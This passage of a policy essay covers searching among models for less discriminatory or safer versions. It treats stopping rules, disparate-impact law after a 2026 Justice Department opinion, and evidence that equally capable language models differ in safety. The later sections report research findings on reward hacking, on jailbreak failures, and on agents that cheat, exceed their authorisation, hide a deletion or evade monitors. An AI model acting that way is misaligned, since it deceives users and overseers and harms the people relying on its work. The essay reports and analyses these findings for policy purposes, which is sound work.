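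The rule determines when a developer may stop, but not whether the search was worth the money. Suppose each model costs $370, the bank values each point of reduction in the gap at $1,000, and the gap stays at 5 points. The bank could stop only after about 100 models, having spent $37,000, although removing the entire gap would be worth just $5,000 to it. It has to keep paying until then because it cannot rule out that the next model will have no gap.

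A regulator could avoid this result by setting a fixed threshold below which an improvement is too small to matter, regardless of what a model costs. If the threshold were a tenth of a point and the remaining gap were 5 points, a firm would need about 450 models.

### Testing the rule on four million models

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* tested the rule on census incomes, employment in Alabama and mortgage applications in New York. In each dataset, the experiments compared white people with everyone else. They used logistic regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which build decision trees one after another to correct earlier mistakes. Each combination of dataset and method used 45 samples of 3,000 people, with 5,000 models trained on each sample. A second round repeated the exercise with Fairlearn, open-source software that limits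 the gap during training. The two rounds produced about four million models in total.

The difference between the largest and smallest gaps was often about 20 points, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. In most cases the researchers could have chosen the fairest model with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where the fairest model was about 5 points less accurate. This is strong evidence of model multiplicity in small models.

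But 20 points is the distance between the extremes of thousands of models, and a typical search would gain much less. In eight of the nine combinations without Fairlearn, the standard deviation of the gap was between 1.0 and 2.1 points. Random forests on the census data had an average gap of 6.0 points and a standard deviation of 1.3. If the gaps followed a bell curve and the developer could measure them perfectly, the best of 60 models would still have a gap of only about 3 points, half the average.

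After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a point on average. In several combinations, the gains were tiny before the tenth model. The rule generally stopped the search tens of models later than necessary, and later still with logistic regression and on the mortgage data.

Changing how a model trains can reduce disparities more than retraining it at random. On the mortgage data, Fairlearn reduced logistic regression's average gap from 30.0 points to 24.1, while accuracy fell from 73.4% to 73.3%. Samad and colleagues, most of whom work at the National Fair Housing Alliance, applied another method of this kind to mortgage models. They report that it reduced racial disparities in loan approvals by 13% without loss of accuracy.

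A firm could therefore prove that more retraining was pointless and still have searched badly, because it kept retraining the wrong kind of model. The researchers present the rule as one part of a larger search. A firm that has gained what it can from retraining should turn to other stages of development, such as the choice of variables. If a firm trained a million models when a hundred would have been enough, a regulator might conclude that the firm had put its effort in the wrong place.

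The guarantee also needs more testing. When the rule used each model's true gap, it failed fewer than ten times in all the simulated searches. But a developer has only the measured gap. When the rule used that instead, the true expected improvement exceeded the bound at some point in up to 38% of searches with ordinary models and up to 48% with Fairlearn. The target was 5%. Failures were rare or absent on the mortgage data.

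The researchers attribute the failures to their artificial set-up, in which a measured gap often identified one particular model, and expect the assumption about luck to hold in real use. They may be right, but until someone checks this on a lender's own data, a court should not treat the result as 95% certain.

### Cheap models and costly ones

Training the four million models took 137 days of processor time, or a little more than three days with many processors working at once. On rented computers, this would cost about $165, or roughly $0.00004 per model. The 450 models that a tenth-of-a-point standard might require would cost about two cents. A lender with a small model could hardly object to the computing cost, though staff time and legal review would cost far more.

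The researchers warn that models in industry may behave differently. Credit models often learn from hundreds of thousands or millions of records, with up to thousands of variables. More data would probably make retrained models more alike, so each new one would improve less on the last and cost more to train, which are both reasons to stop sooner. Upturn's *The Fair Lending Model*, which draws on 35 interviews across the lending industry, found that firms vary widely in how they search for less discriminatory algorithms, so a regulator can't simply adopt what lenders already do.

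The mathematics applies to any harm that a developer can score on a fixed scale, not only discrimination. For example, the score could be the share of test conversations in which a language model deceives the user. But the method needs many models, and a developer of large language models could repeat the full training only a few times. If it trained five models and the best deceived users in 5% of tests, it could claim only that a sixth would reduce this rate by at most 3.3 percentage points on average, or two-thirds of the remaining harm. That would give a regulator almost no reason to accept that the search was finished.

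The rule is much more useful when candidates are cheap. The researchers' example is someone who generates many prompts for a language model at random and keeps the best. A developer could test a thousand prompts at little expense and then show that testing one more would be unlikely to help.

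## The Justice Department's 2026 opinion and the state laws that remain

A lender with a small model can search for fairer versions for a few dollars, but since April 2025 the federal government has been dismantling the rules that gave lenders a legal reason to do so. That month President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). The order's aim is to eliminate such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

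The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch on the law, made the fullest legal argument for this policy on 9 June 2026 in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, had asked the Office in February whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as her agency interpreted them, and the Office answered that they were not.

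### The argument from equal protection

The Constitution forbids government to discriminate by race unless it can pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding form of judicial review. Government may not push private companies into discriminating either. The Office of Legal Counsel adds that nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than another, so an employer that can be liable for the effect alone has a reason to adjust its hiring by race to avoid liability. The Office calls the result a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate". In its view, disparate impact is constitutional only as a kind of evidence, used to "smoke out" employers who probably meant to discriminate.

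The step from liability to quotas is doubtful, because an employer with a disparity can instead show that its test works, or switch to another that works as well and excludes fewer people. The Office replies that the Uniform Guidelines make the first option too burdensome. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for one kind of validity study, and mentions a popular 192-page handbook that employers use to understand the requirements. This is decent evidence that the Guidelines are cumbersome, but the Office gives no data on how many employers respond by hiring to a quota.

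*Griggs* is an awkward precedent for this theory. The lower courts had found that Duke Power did not intend to discriminate, yet the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company. The Office answers that those findings were controversial, because the company had rigidly segregated its jobs and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. The Office may well be right about Duke Power, but the justices did not rely on that argument. They wrote that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

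The Office draws on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a Supreme Court case about congressional districts, to read intent into a law about effects. Congress had amended section 2 of the Voting Rights Act to forbid certain discriminatory results, but the Court held that the section imposes liability only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Anyone who challenges a map must also offer another that meets all of the state's legitimate aims "just as well".

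The Office would apply both requirements to employment, but the analogy to redistricting is incomplete. States draw electoral districts, so a map drawn with race in mind is an act of government, whereas most employers are private. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also sets its own test for disparate impact, which does not mention intent.

Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson have written a reply for the *Texas Law Review Online*. In the abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they argue that the Office misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute's text and purpose.

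### Three changes to a disparate-impact case

The Office relies on constitutional avoidance rather than proposing to strike down Title VII. Under this rule, if a statute has two fairly possible readings and one raises serious constitutional doubts, the other should prevail. The Office's reading would change each step of a Title VII case.

| Step | Existing law | The Office's reading |
|---|---|---|
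| The worker shows a disparity | She must identify the practice that causes it | The same, but her first complaint must already contain facts that plausibly show causation |
| The employer justifies the practice | It must be job-related and consistent with business necessity | It need only be a rational way to serve a valid purpose, and tests are presumed job-related |
| The worker offers an alternative | Courts disagree on how effective it must be | It must be equally effective, counting cost and other burdens |

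The stricter rule on causation could hurt a plaintiff challenging an algorithm, because she may not know which of its many variables produced the disparity. However, Title VII allows a court to treat a whole decision process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis, an exception the Office does not discuss. That exception seems to fit hiring models well. The employer could still argue that the model only reflects differences that arose elsewhere, such as in schools.

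The easier justification would rule out the approach through the courts that Black and colleagues proposed, which relied partly on the ordinary meaning of "necessary". The Office reads that word to mean "appropriate" and "helpful", and cites in support *M'Culloch v. Maryland*, an 1819 case on the powers of Congress. To defend itself, an employer would then only need to show that its model is a sensible way to choose staff, whether or not it had looked for another.

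With the equivalence margin at zero, an employer whose model matched the figures of the bank's Model A could still lose a case because of an alternative like Model B, which makes the same number of mistakes and costs no more to run. But if the same standard governed lending, Upstart could have rejected Model 2, which would have settled the dispute over margins.

Even an alternative that performs equally well might not be enough to override the employer's choice. The Office adds that if an alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer's assessment should stand. Measured accuracy always varies somewhat with the test data, so a determined employer could make almost any comparison between two models debatable.

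The statutory basis for this third change is weak. When the Office summarises the relevant clause of Title VII, it adds the bracketed words "equally effective", which are not in the statute. It cites *Wards Cove* for the standard but does not mention that the 1991 Act's cut-off date excludes that decision. *Watson* is better authority because it predates the cut-off, though it had no majority on this point.

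The theory of intent also fits poorly with model multiplicity. The Office reasons that an employer that rejects an alternative with no drawbacks probably wanted the discriminatory effect. This makes sense if the employer knew about the alternative. But a developer that trains one model and stops hasn't rejected any alternative, and the model's disparity may come from indifference alone.

The First Circuit rejected a similar reading in *Jones*. If courts adopted the Office's view, firms would have an even stronger reason not to search for safer models.

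### What has happened to the federal rules

Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that the opinion binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, and not the courts. Title VII itself is unchanged, and private suits and state-law claims are also unaffected, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Crowell & Moring nevertheless expects defendants to use the Office's arguments in court.

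The administration can withdraw the agency rules itself. The Uniform Guidelines, which include a clause on making a reasonable effort to find alternatives, were still in effect when the Office wrote its opinion. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review. The withdrawal does not yet appear to be final. The Office criticizes the Guidelines' rules on validity studies and doesn't mention the clause on alternatives, but a full rescission would remove that clause too.

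The EEOC rescinded a related document, its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. In October it voted to rescind another, its guidance on arrest and conviction records, which had warned employers that background checks could have a disparate impact.

On 14 January 2026, HUD proposed deleting its disparate-impact rule for housing, but it does not seem to have issued a final rule. *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) points out that, without the rule, courts would have to decide when disparate-impact claims are viable without any test from the agency. Deleting the rule would not end these claims, because the Supreme Court has already held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact.

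No such ruling exists for credit, where the change is complete. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the Bureau published its final rule on 22 April 2026. Since 21 July, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has expressly excluded the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact. The Bureau had directed card lenders to search for fairer models, but it now holds that the statute does not cover disparate impact.

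The same rule blocks the special purpose credit program that Upstart had proposed to its monitor as a compromise. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the new conditions practically eliminate such programs at for-profit lenders.

Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that it is unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading of the statute. They do not have to defer to it, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* in 2024 that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. The Office cites that ruling against the EEOC's old guidance, but it applies equally to the Bureau's new regulation.

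The Federal Trade Commission has also given up discrimination cases based on disparate impact. It argues that they exceed its authority and effectively require companies to take race into account, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. That removes a possible enforcer that Black and colleagues had suggested.

Federal agencies have also rescinded disparate-impact rules for schools and other recipients of federal money. The Justice Department rescinded its provisions in December 2025, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. The Education Department followed in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

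The Office of Legal Counsel declined to address federal age discrimination law in its opinion because the Constitution does not treat age as it treats race. The opinion therefore does not affect Derek Mobley's age claims against Workday.

### State enforcement

The attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states responded on 17 September 2026 with the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argue that neither the President nor a federal agency can rewrite a statute by order or memorandum. The guidance covers housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026). The group includes California, New York and Illinois, so a company that lends or recruits nationally can hardly ignore the guidance.

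The attorneys general describe an unjustified disparate impact as one that harms or excludes people unnecessarily, "even when more inclusive or less harmful options are available". They also recommend collecting data to check whether policies are fair. Their guidance lends some support to searching for less harmful options but does not require it. A footnote states that the guidance creates no obligations beyond existing law.

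Massachusetts has gone further in an individual case. In July 2025 Earnest, which makes and refinances student loans, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the state's attorney general, including that it had failed to test its automated underwriting for disparate impact. One of the variables was the average default rate at an applicant's college, which she alleged put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Much the same problem had led to Upstart's monitor five years earlier.

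The settlement required Earnest to set up oversight of its models, including regular fair-lending testing. In this case, a state imposed by agreement what federal examiners had stopped asking for. But the settlement binds only Earnest, and no court ruled on whether the law had already required the testing.

In December 2025, New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted general regulations on disparate impact under the state's anti-discrimination statute. They cover employment, housing and lending, including decisions made with automated tools.

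New Jersey and Massachusetts could keep their own standards if the Supreme Court only read Title VII more narrowly. But if the Court held that liability for racial effects violates equal protection, that ruling would bind the states too.

### Whether comparing models amounts to deciding by race

The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than the others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination under Title VII. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable, and New Haven lacked one.

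The Court declined to decide whether, under the Constitution, even a well-founded fear of liability could justify treating people differently by race. Justice Scalia, who agreed with the result, wrote that the Court had only postponed the "evil day" when it would have to choose between disparate impact and equal protection.

The Office of Legal Counsel would now make that choice. It maintains that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and that the victims are the members of the group who are "balanced down". If the two groups in the lending example were white and Black applicants instead of men and women, a bank that replaced Model A with Model B would cut white approvals from 70% to 50%, and it would do so because of the racial gap. The Office's principle would apply even if neither model used race as an input.

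Model multiplicity makes this problem worse because a bank choosing between equally accurate models can't cite accuracy as its reason. One model's smaller racial gap may be the only reason the bank has for choosing it.

A good reply is that the city in *Ricci* acted after the firefighters had taken the exam, and took away results they had earned. The Court observed that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design one that is fair to people of every race. Comparing candidate models before deployment looks much more like designing a test than discarding its results, because no applicant has a score to lose and nobody is entitled to the model that a developer happened to train first.

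Developers can take race into account in several ways, however, and the reply does not protect all of them equally.

| What the developer does | Where race enters | How well the reply works |
|---|---|---|
| Measures each candidate's approval rates by race | Only in the test report | Very well |
| Deploys the tied candidate with the smaller gap | In the choice of one rule for everybody | Well, unless courts adopt the Office's principle |
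| Trains a model to shrink the gap | In the rule's internal weights | Less well |
| Sets a different passing score for each race | In decisions about individuals | Not at all, and Title VII expressly forbids it for employment tests |

The Office is uneasy even about measuring disparities. It complains that employers cannot know whether they have a disparity until they look for one, so the Guidelines end up "injecting racial considerations" into the evaluation of nearly every practice. Taken literally, this would count against any law that required a company to find out whom its model rejects. The argument is too broad, because the Office itself accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, and those statistics have to be collected before anyone can use them.

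The Office cites *Callais* and an opinion by Justice Alito for its claim about neutral actions. But Alito's opinion is not the law, because he was dissenting from the Court's refusal to hear a challenge to a Virginia school's admissions policy. Under current precedent, the better view is that a developer may test how candidate models' results differ by race and choose among the models before deployment. It is hard to predict how long that will remain the better view, because *Callais* suggests the present Court is willing to reinterpret a familiar civil rights statute to keep race out of government decisions.

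A mandatory search is more open to constitutional challenge than a voluntary one, because the Constitution restrains governments and not private banks. Lawmakers could lower the risk by requiring firms to compare outcomes for every group, including white applicants, without requiring a particular ratio between them. A threshold like the 0.90 that Upstart's monitor used is easier to defend as a trigger for further testing than as a target a model must reach. The constitutional objection is also weaker for sex than for race, because courts review distinctions by sex less strictly.

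A record of the search might even help a firm that wants to replace a model already in use. New Haven lost partly because it could not show that an equally valid and less discriminatory test was available. An employer that had compared its model with fifty alternatives would find it much easier to show that such a model was available.

### The consequence for safety

The constitutional objection is to sorting people by race. A developer that chooses the language model that deceives users least, or the driving software with the fewest crashes, is sorting models by their behaviour. If the Office's argument does not extend even to age discrimination, it can't plausibly extend to accident rates. The objection would apply only where a safety test compared racial groups, for example to check whether a medical model makes more dangerous errors for Black patients than for white ones.

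The damage to the analogy is more serious. In 2024, someone proposing a duty to search for safer models could have cited the Uniform Guidelines and the Bureau's supervision of lenders to show that federal law already expected something similar of employers and lenders. By December 2026, the Guidelines were close to withdrawal and the Bureau had reversed its position. Federal law now retains mainly the third step of a disparate-impact case, where the plaintiff has to produce the alternative herself. A safety duty would probably need a new statute or support from another body of law.

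Some of the Office's reasoning would also apply to the duty in that debate. The Office wants courts to give businesses leeway in defining their own goals, to resolve doubts about an alternative's cost or performance in the company's favour, and to distrust documentation rules that only specialists can follow. An AI developer could raise all of these points against a duty to search for safer models without mentioning race.

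## Language models with equal capability and different safety

A developer choosing among language models for safety would mostly avoid the dispute over race. But the choice would matter only if equally capable models differ in how safely they behave, and the evidence from lending can't show whether they do.

Researchers noticed the general problem before chatbots became common. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data from the same source as the training data. They put such models through stress tests, which recreate conditions that the ordinary test leaves out. Models for detecting eye disease that differed only in their random seed scored about the same on photographs from familiar cameras, but their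 scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. They found similar results in image recognition, language processing and predictions from medical records. Models that did equally well on the ordinary test could therefore differ by chance in how they behaved elsewhere.

### Behaviour that capability tests leave unmeasured

A lending model's error rate limits how large a gap its mistakes can create, but a language model's capability score does not limit most of its other behaviour. A programming test measures whether the code works, not what the model would do if a user asked for help with a crime or if lying would make a task easier. Two models could each solve 90% of the problems even if one never deceived users and the other deceived them in half of its conversations.

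Even without a limit, such differences may not occur. Every run of a training recipe might produce a model that behaves the same way, in which case a developer could train a hundred models and find none safer than the others.

Capability and safety are also not always independent, because some misbehaviour raises the capability score. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), proves a result about the case where a model writes k answers to a question and a scoring rule picks the best. If higher-scoring answers are more likely to be misaligned, meaning that they show some behaviour the developer did not want, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be misaligned as a random one, and the risk grows or stays the same as k increases. If higher-scoring answers are less likely to be misaligned, picking the best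 one reduces the risk.

Their result concerns answers, but the same reasoning applies to choosing among models. Suppose that 10% of a developer's candidate models cheat on programming tests, and that cheating gives them the highest scores. If the developer picks the top scorer of 20 candidates, it will pick one that cheats unless none of the 20 do, which means 88% of the time. A developer that ignores safety may therefore do worse on safety than one that chooses at random.

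### Repeating the same recipe

The best way to test whether equally capable models differ in safety is to train several models with the same recipe and compare them. Van der Wal and colleagues found that performance and learning were largely stable across random seeds, apart from a few outlier runs. This suggests that models trained with the same recipe are often equally capable. But the study provides little evidence about safety, because its models were small and had no post-training to teach them to refuse harmful requests.

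Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, added that missing stage. They started with 75 one-billion-parameter models, pretrained on 25 datasets with three seeds each. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which made 150 models. They then ran each model 20 times on each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's refusals.

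Models from the same pretraining run failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models trained on the same data in different pretraining runs, and 0.779 when the data also differed. Which attacks succeed therefore depends much more on random differences between pretraining runs than on the data.

For a search, how often a model fails matters more than where it fails. The choice of data accounted for 49% of the variance in failure rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety training for 19%. About half of the variance came from chance, so a developer could look for a safer model by repeating its recipe. The estimates are rough, since the interval for the pretraining run's share is 16% to 59%. Shares of variance also don't show how many percentage points safer the best run was. Models with the same data, size and amount of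 training are probably close in capability, but the study did not select them for equal scores.

The high correlation is a problem for a search among frontier models, which would have to vary mostly post-training, because variants that share a pretraining run may share most of their weak points. However, a real developer would vary more than the order of examples, and might be able to vary pretraining without repeating the whole run. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which branches of one pretraining run differed only in the last 1% of the text, yet refused differently after identical post-training.

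They also repeated one pretraining run twice on their own hardware, using its original seed. The new models agreed with the original only slightly more than a model trained with a different seed would. A developer that recorded only the seed and the recipe therefore could not recreate a rejected candidate for a regulator, so it would have to keep the model itself.

Safety can also vary with the random seed used in later stages of training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) with five seeds each. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a one-billion-parameter model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, a meaningful difference between models that a developer would otherwise treat as the same. But fine-tuning made every model substantially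 more harmful, whatever the seed, so a developer worried about harm would do better to change the fine-tuning than to repeat it with other seeds.

### Runs that learn to cheat and runs that don't

Larger models can also turn out differently across training runs. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. In five separate runs, they trained Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 103 programming problems whose tests contained wrong answers, so the model could pass only by cheating. They then scored each resulting model on ten measures of misalignment, including whether it would use blackmail to avoid monitoring or frame a colleague to gain influence.

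Runs that learned to cheat also became more misaligned in general, with average scores from 0.25 to 0.36 on a scale where 1 is the worst. Runs that never learned to cheat showed no such increase. Chance therefore determined whether a serious problem arose at all, a much larger effect than a few points of variation. But a developer that kept the run with the highest training reward would have discarded the runs that did not cheat, since honest answers could not pass the tests.

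The experiment is limited evidence for a search because the training deliberately rewarded cheating and the runs were not required to match on capability. It shows how far runs can diverge when training goes wrong, but they may diverge less in ordinary development.

Changing the training recipe had larger and more predictable effects than repeating it. In some runs, the training prompt included a statement that cheating was acceptable. Those models still cheated, but they otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. In four other runs, the model was first trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. These runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55, all worse than any run without the documents. The prompt may not help every model, however. Jose and Stastny note that another group found no measurable benefit from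 it.

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) gives the clearest example of equal capability, and a reason to expect less from training with new seeds. Its researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write programs, using three seeds for each version of the recipe. One version solved 61.7% of hard problems, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points between seeds, and 17.3% of its programs ran out of time or memory, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Choosing the best of three such runs would probably lower the second figure by only a point or two.

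Another version, which used more of the available tests during training, solved 61.6% of the problems but consistently ran out of time or memory less often. Slow programs are not much of a safety problem, and the two versions mostly differ in how they fail, as the two lending models did. Still, the versions are equally capable and behave differently, and the developer could have found this difference by changing the training recipe.

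Premise 2 is therefore plausible for language models but much less well supported than it is for lending. Safety varies between runs, sometimes greatly, but few experiments have limited the comparison to equally capable models. The evidence also favours searching by varying training methods rather than by repeatedly changing the seed.

### How many runs it takes to compare two recipes

A developer that compares training recipes has to separate the effect of the recipe from random variation between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had compared recipes after running each one only once. When the researchers changed only the seed, the variation between runs was about twice the error bar usually quoted, which reflects only the limited number of test questions.

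*What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates how many runs a fair comparison needs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference the developer hopes to detect, the number of runs for each recipe is roughly

n = 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between recipes and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. With the standard deviation of five percentage points that researchers measured in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, the developer would need 16 runs per recipe to detect a difference of five points, 44 for three points and about 99 for two.

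In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to decide when to speak in a group conversation. They trained it in two ways. One rewarded only correct decisions, and the other also rewarded the model when its decision depended on the reasoning it had written down. People who monitor a model by reading its reasoning would want that dependence. Models trained in the two ways made about equally good decisions. But across three seeds for each, the extra reward appeared to help with some seeds and do harm with others. A developer that had trained only one model each way could have reported either result.

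These numbers matter most to a regulator that wants to require a particular method because it makes models safer. A developer that only has to choose a model for release has an easier problem. Users will interact only with the released model, so the developer needs to know how that model behaves rather than the average across a hundred training runs. This requires more test prompts but no more training.

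A method that reduces one harm may increase another. Africa and Mani applied seven methods of making a model's answers more consistent to 108 models that had learned to misbehave. The best two methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs. But no method reduced sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, in more than 42% of runs, and one reduced it in only 12%. A developer that compared these candidates only on reward hacking would often have released a more sycophantic model.

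### Differences between developers

Much larger differences appear between companies. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) cheat on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

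Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

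These figures are good evidence that a useful agent does not have to cheat often, but weak evidence that a search would help the companies whose models cheat most. The models differ in size, data, training methods and capability, and nobody outside the companies knows which of these differences affects how often they cheat. Google cannot deploy a competitor's model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and if it retrained Gemini 3.8 Flash a hundred times, it might get a hundred models that cheat about as much as the current one.

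Comparisons between models from the same company come closer to the question. Gray Swan measured a rate of 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, more than twice the rate for Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released within a week of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model exceeds its authorisation when given a difficult or impossible task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. A developer can evidently improve a great deal from one model to the next, but these models were not equally capable alternatives either.

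All of these rates also depend on whether the cheating is detected. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning and actions and labels any cheating it finds. Because the monitor may miss some, the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. A model that hides its cheating well would get a better score than one that cheats just as often but openly.

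### Why the best score is partly luck

Premise 4 requires the developer to measure harm well enough to compare candidates. Suppose a developer tests 20 candidates on 200 prompts each, and every candidate misbehaves in exactly 5% of conversations. On average, a candidate will fail on 10 prompts, but the results will vary by chance. The best candidate will typically fail on four or five prompts, a failure rate of 2% to 2.5%, while the worst will have a rate of about 8%. In 72% of such searches, the best rate will be 2.5% or lower, so the developer will seem to have at least halved the harm without reducing it at all.

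If the candidates' true rates differ, choosing the one with the lowest score helps, but less than the score suggests. The table shows average results for 20 candidates. In the last two rows, their true rates vary around 5% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The calculation assumes that the true rates and the test errors follow a bell curve.

| True rates of the 20 candidates | Prompts per candidate | Best score | True rate of the chosen model |
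|---|---|---|---|
| All 5% | 200 | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| All 5% | 2,000 | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| Vary around 5% | 200 | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Vary around 5% | 2,000 | 2.9% | 3.3% |

With 200 prompts, the developer in the third row would report an improvement of 3.4 points when the actual improvement was one point. Using 2,000 prompts would make the reported figure more accurate and improve the developer's choice of model. Extra prompts also cost a developer of large models much less than extra training runs, so it should usually test its existing candidates more thoroughly before it trains new ones.

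Repeating each prompt helps too, because a language model may respond differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that when researchers repeated the same request, models switched between refusing and complying at an average rate of 7.8% at the most predictable setting and 19.4% at a setting that allows more variety. Researchers who try each prompt only once may judge a model safe on a prompt that it would fail on the next attempt.

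The choice of prompts can also favour the alternatives over the baseline. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of their prompts that most often made one model fail and tried them on other models. To keep chance failures from inflating the first model's failure rate, they selected the prompts using half of its answers and measured the rate on the other half. A model from a different pretraining run on the same data failed on these prompts about 7% less often than the first model did. If a developer compared candidates using prompts that had exposed weaknesses in its baseline, a new candidate could look safer only because nobody had looked for its weaknesses.

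### Fresh tests and a certificate

A developer can check for lucky scores by testing the chosen model again on prompts that were not used to choose it. In the example where all 20 candidates misbehave 5% of the time, the winner would fail on about 10 of 200 fresh prompts, and the apparent improvement would disappear. The developer should test the baseline on the same fresh prompts. If a candidate had really halved the rate from 5% to 2.5%, the developer would need to test each of the two models on about 900 prompts to have an 80% chance of confirming it. The developer could not keep reusing those prompts, because if the first winner failed and it tried the second candidate, then the third, the prompts would become part of the selection.

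Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *StepCOPS*, turn this idea into a formal certificate. Their candidates include different checkpoints, instructions and settings for generating text, many of which cost almost nothing to create. A jury of five other AI models scores every response from 0 to 100. The method looks for a floor, a score that at least 90% of a candidate's responses reach, because a good average can hide some terrible responses. It has five steps:

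1. Fix the candidates, the jury and all the rules.
2. Test every candidate on 4,000 prompts. Propose as its floor the score that 7.5% of its responses fall below.
3. Test every candidate on 2,500 fresh prompts and count the responses below its proposed floor.
4. Certify the floor if so few responses fall below it that luck is an unlikely explanation.
5. Choose the candidate with the highest certified floor, or none if no floor is high enough.

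If 10% of a candidate's responses fell below its floor, about 250 of the 2,500 responses in the third step would do so. A count of around 190 would be strong evidence that the true share is smaller. Testing 24 candidates makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck, so the method requires stronger evidence from each. The candidate with the strongest evidence passes only if the probability of getting such a result by luck is at most 0.05/24, or about 0.2%. The limit for the next candidate is 0.05/23, and so on until one fails.

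In 500 trials with 24 candidates and 11 public sets of test questions, the chosen candidate's floor was valid 96.4% of the time, against a target of 95%. The method chose no candidate in 2.4% of trials. Its floors were 1.5 points higher than those from two simpler methods. The method, unlike the statistical rule for stopping a search, does not assume that the candidates come independently from the same random procedure, so a developer could use it on checkpoints from a single run.

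Another version by Shihab and colleagues sets a minimum safety level in advance and then picks the best performer among the candidates that meet it. This reverses the duty in the lending proposal, which is to look for the least harmful model among equally good ones. This approach would not need an equivalence margin, but someone would have to decide how safe a model must be.

The certificate covers the jury's score, not actual harm, as its inventors stress. It holds only for conversations like those in the test and doesn't cover changes after release. The 90% standard is also much too lenient for serious harms. A model that gave disastrous answers to 5% of prompts could still have a high floor, because the floor doesn't reflect how bad the lowest responses are. A developer could require 99.9% of responses to reach the floor, but would then need far more prompts.

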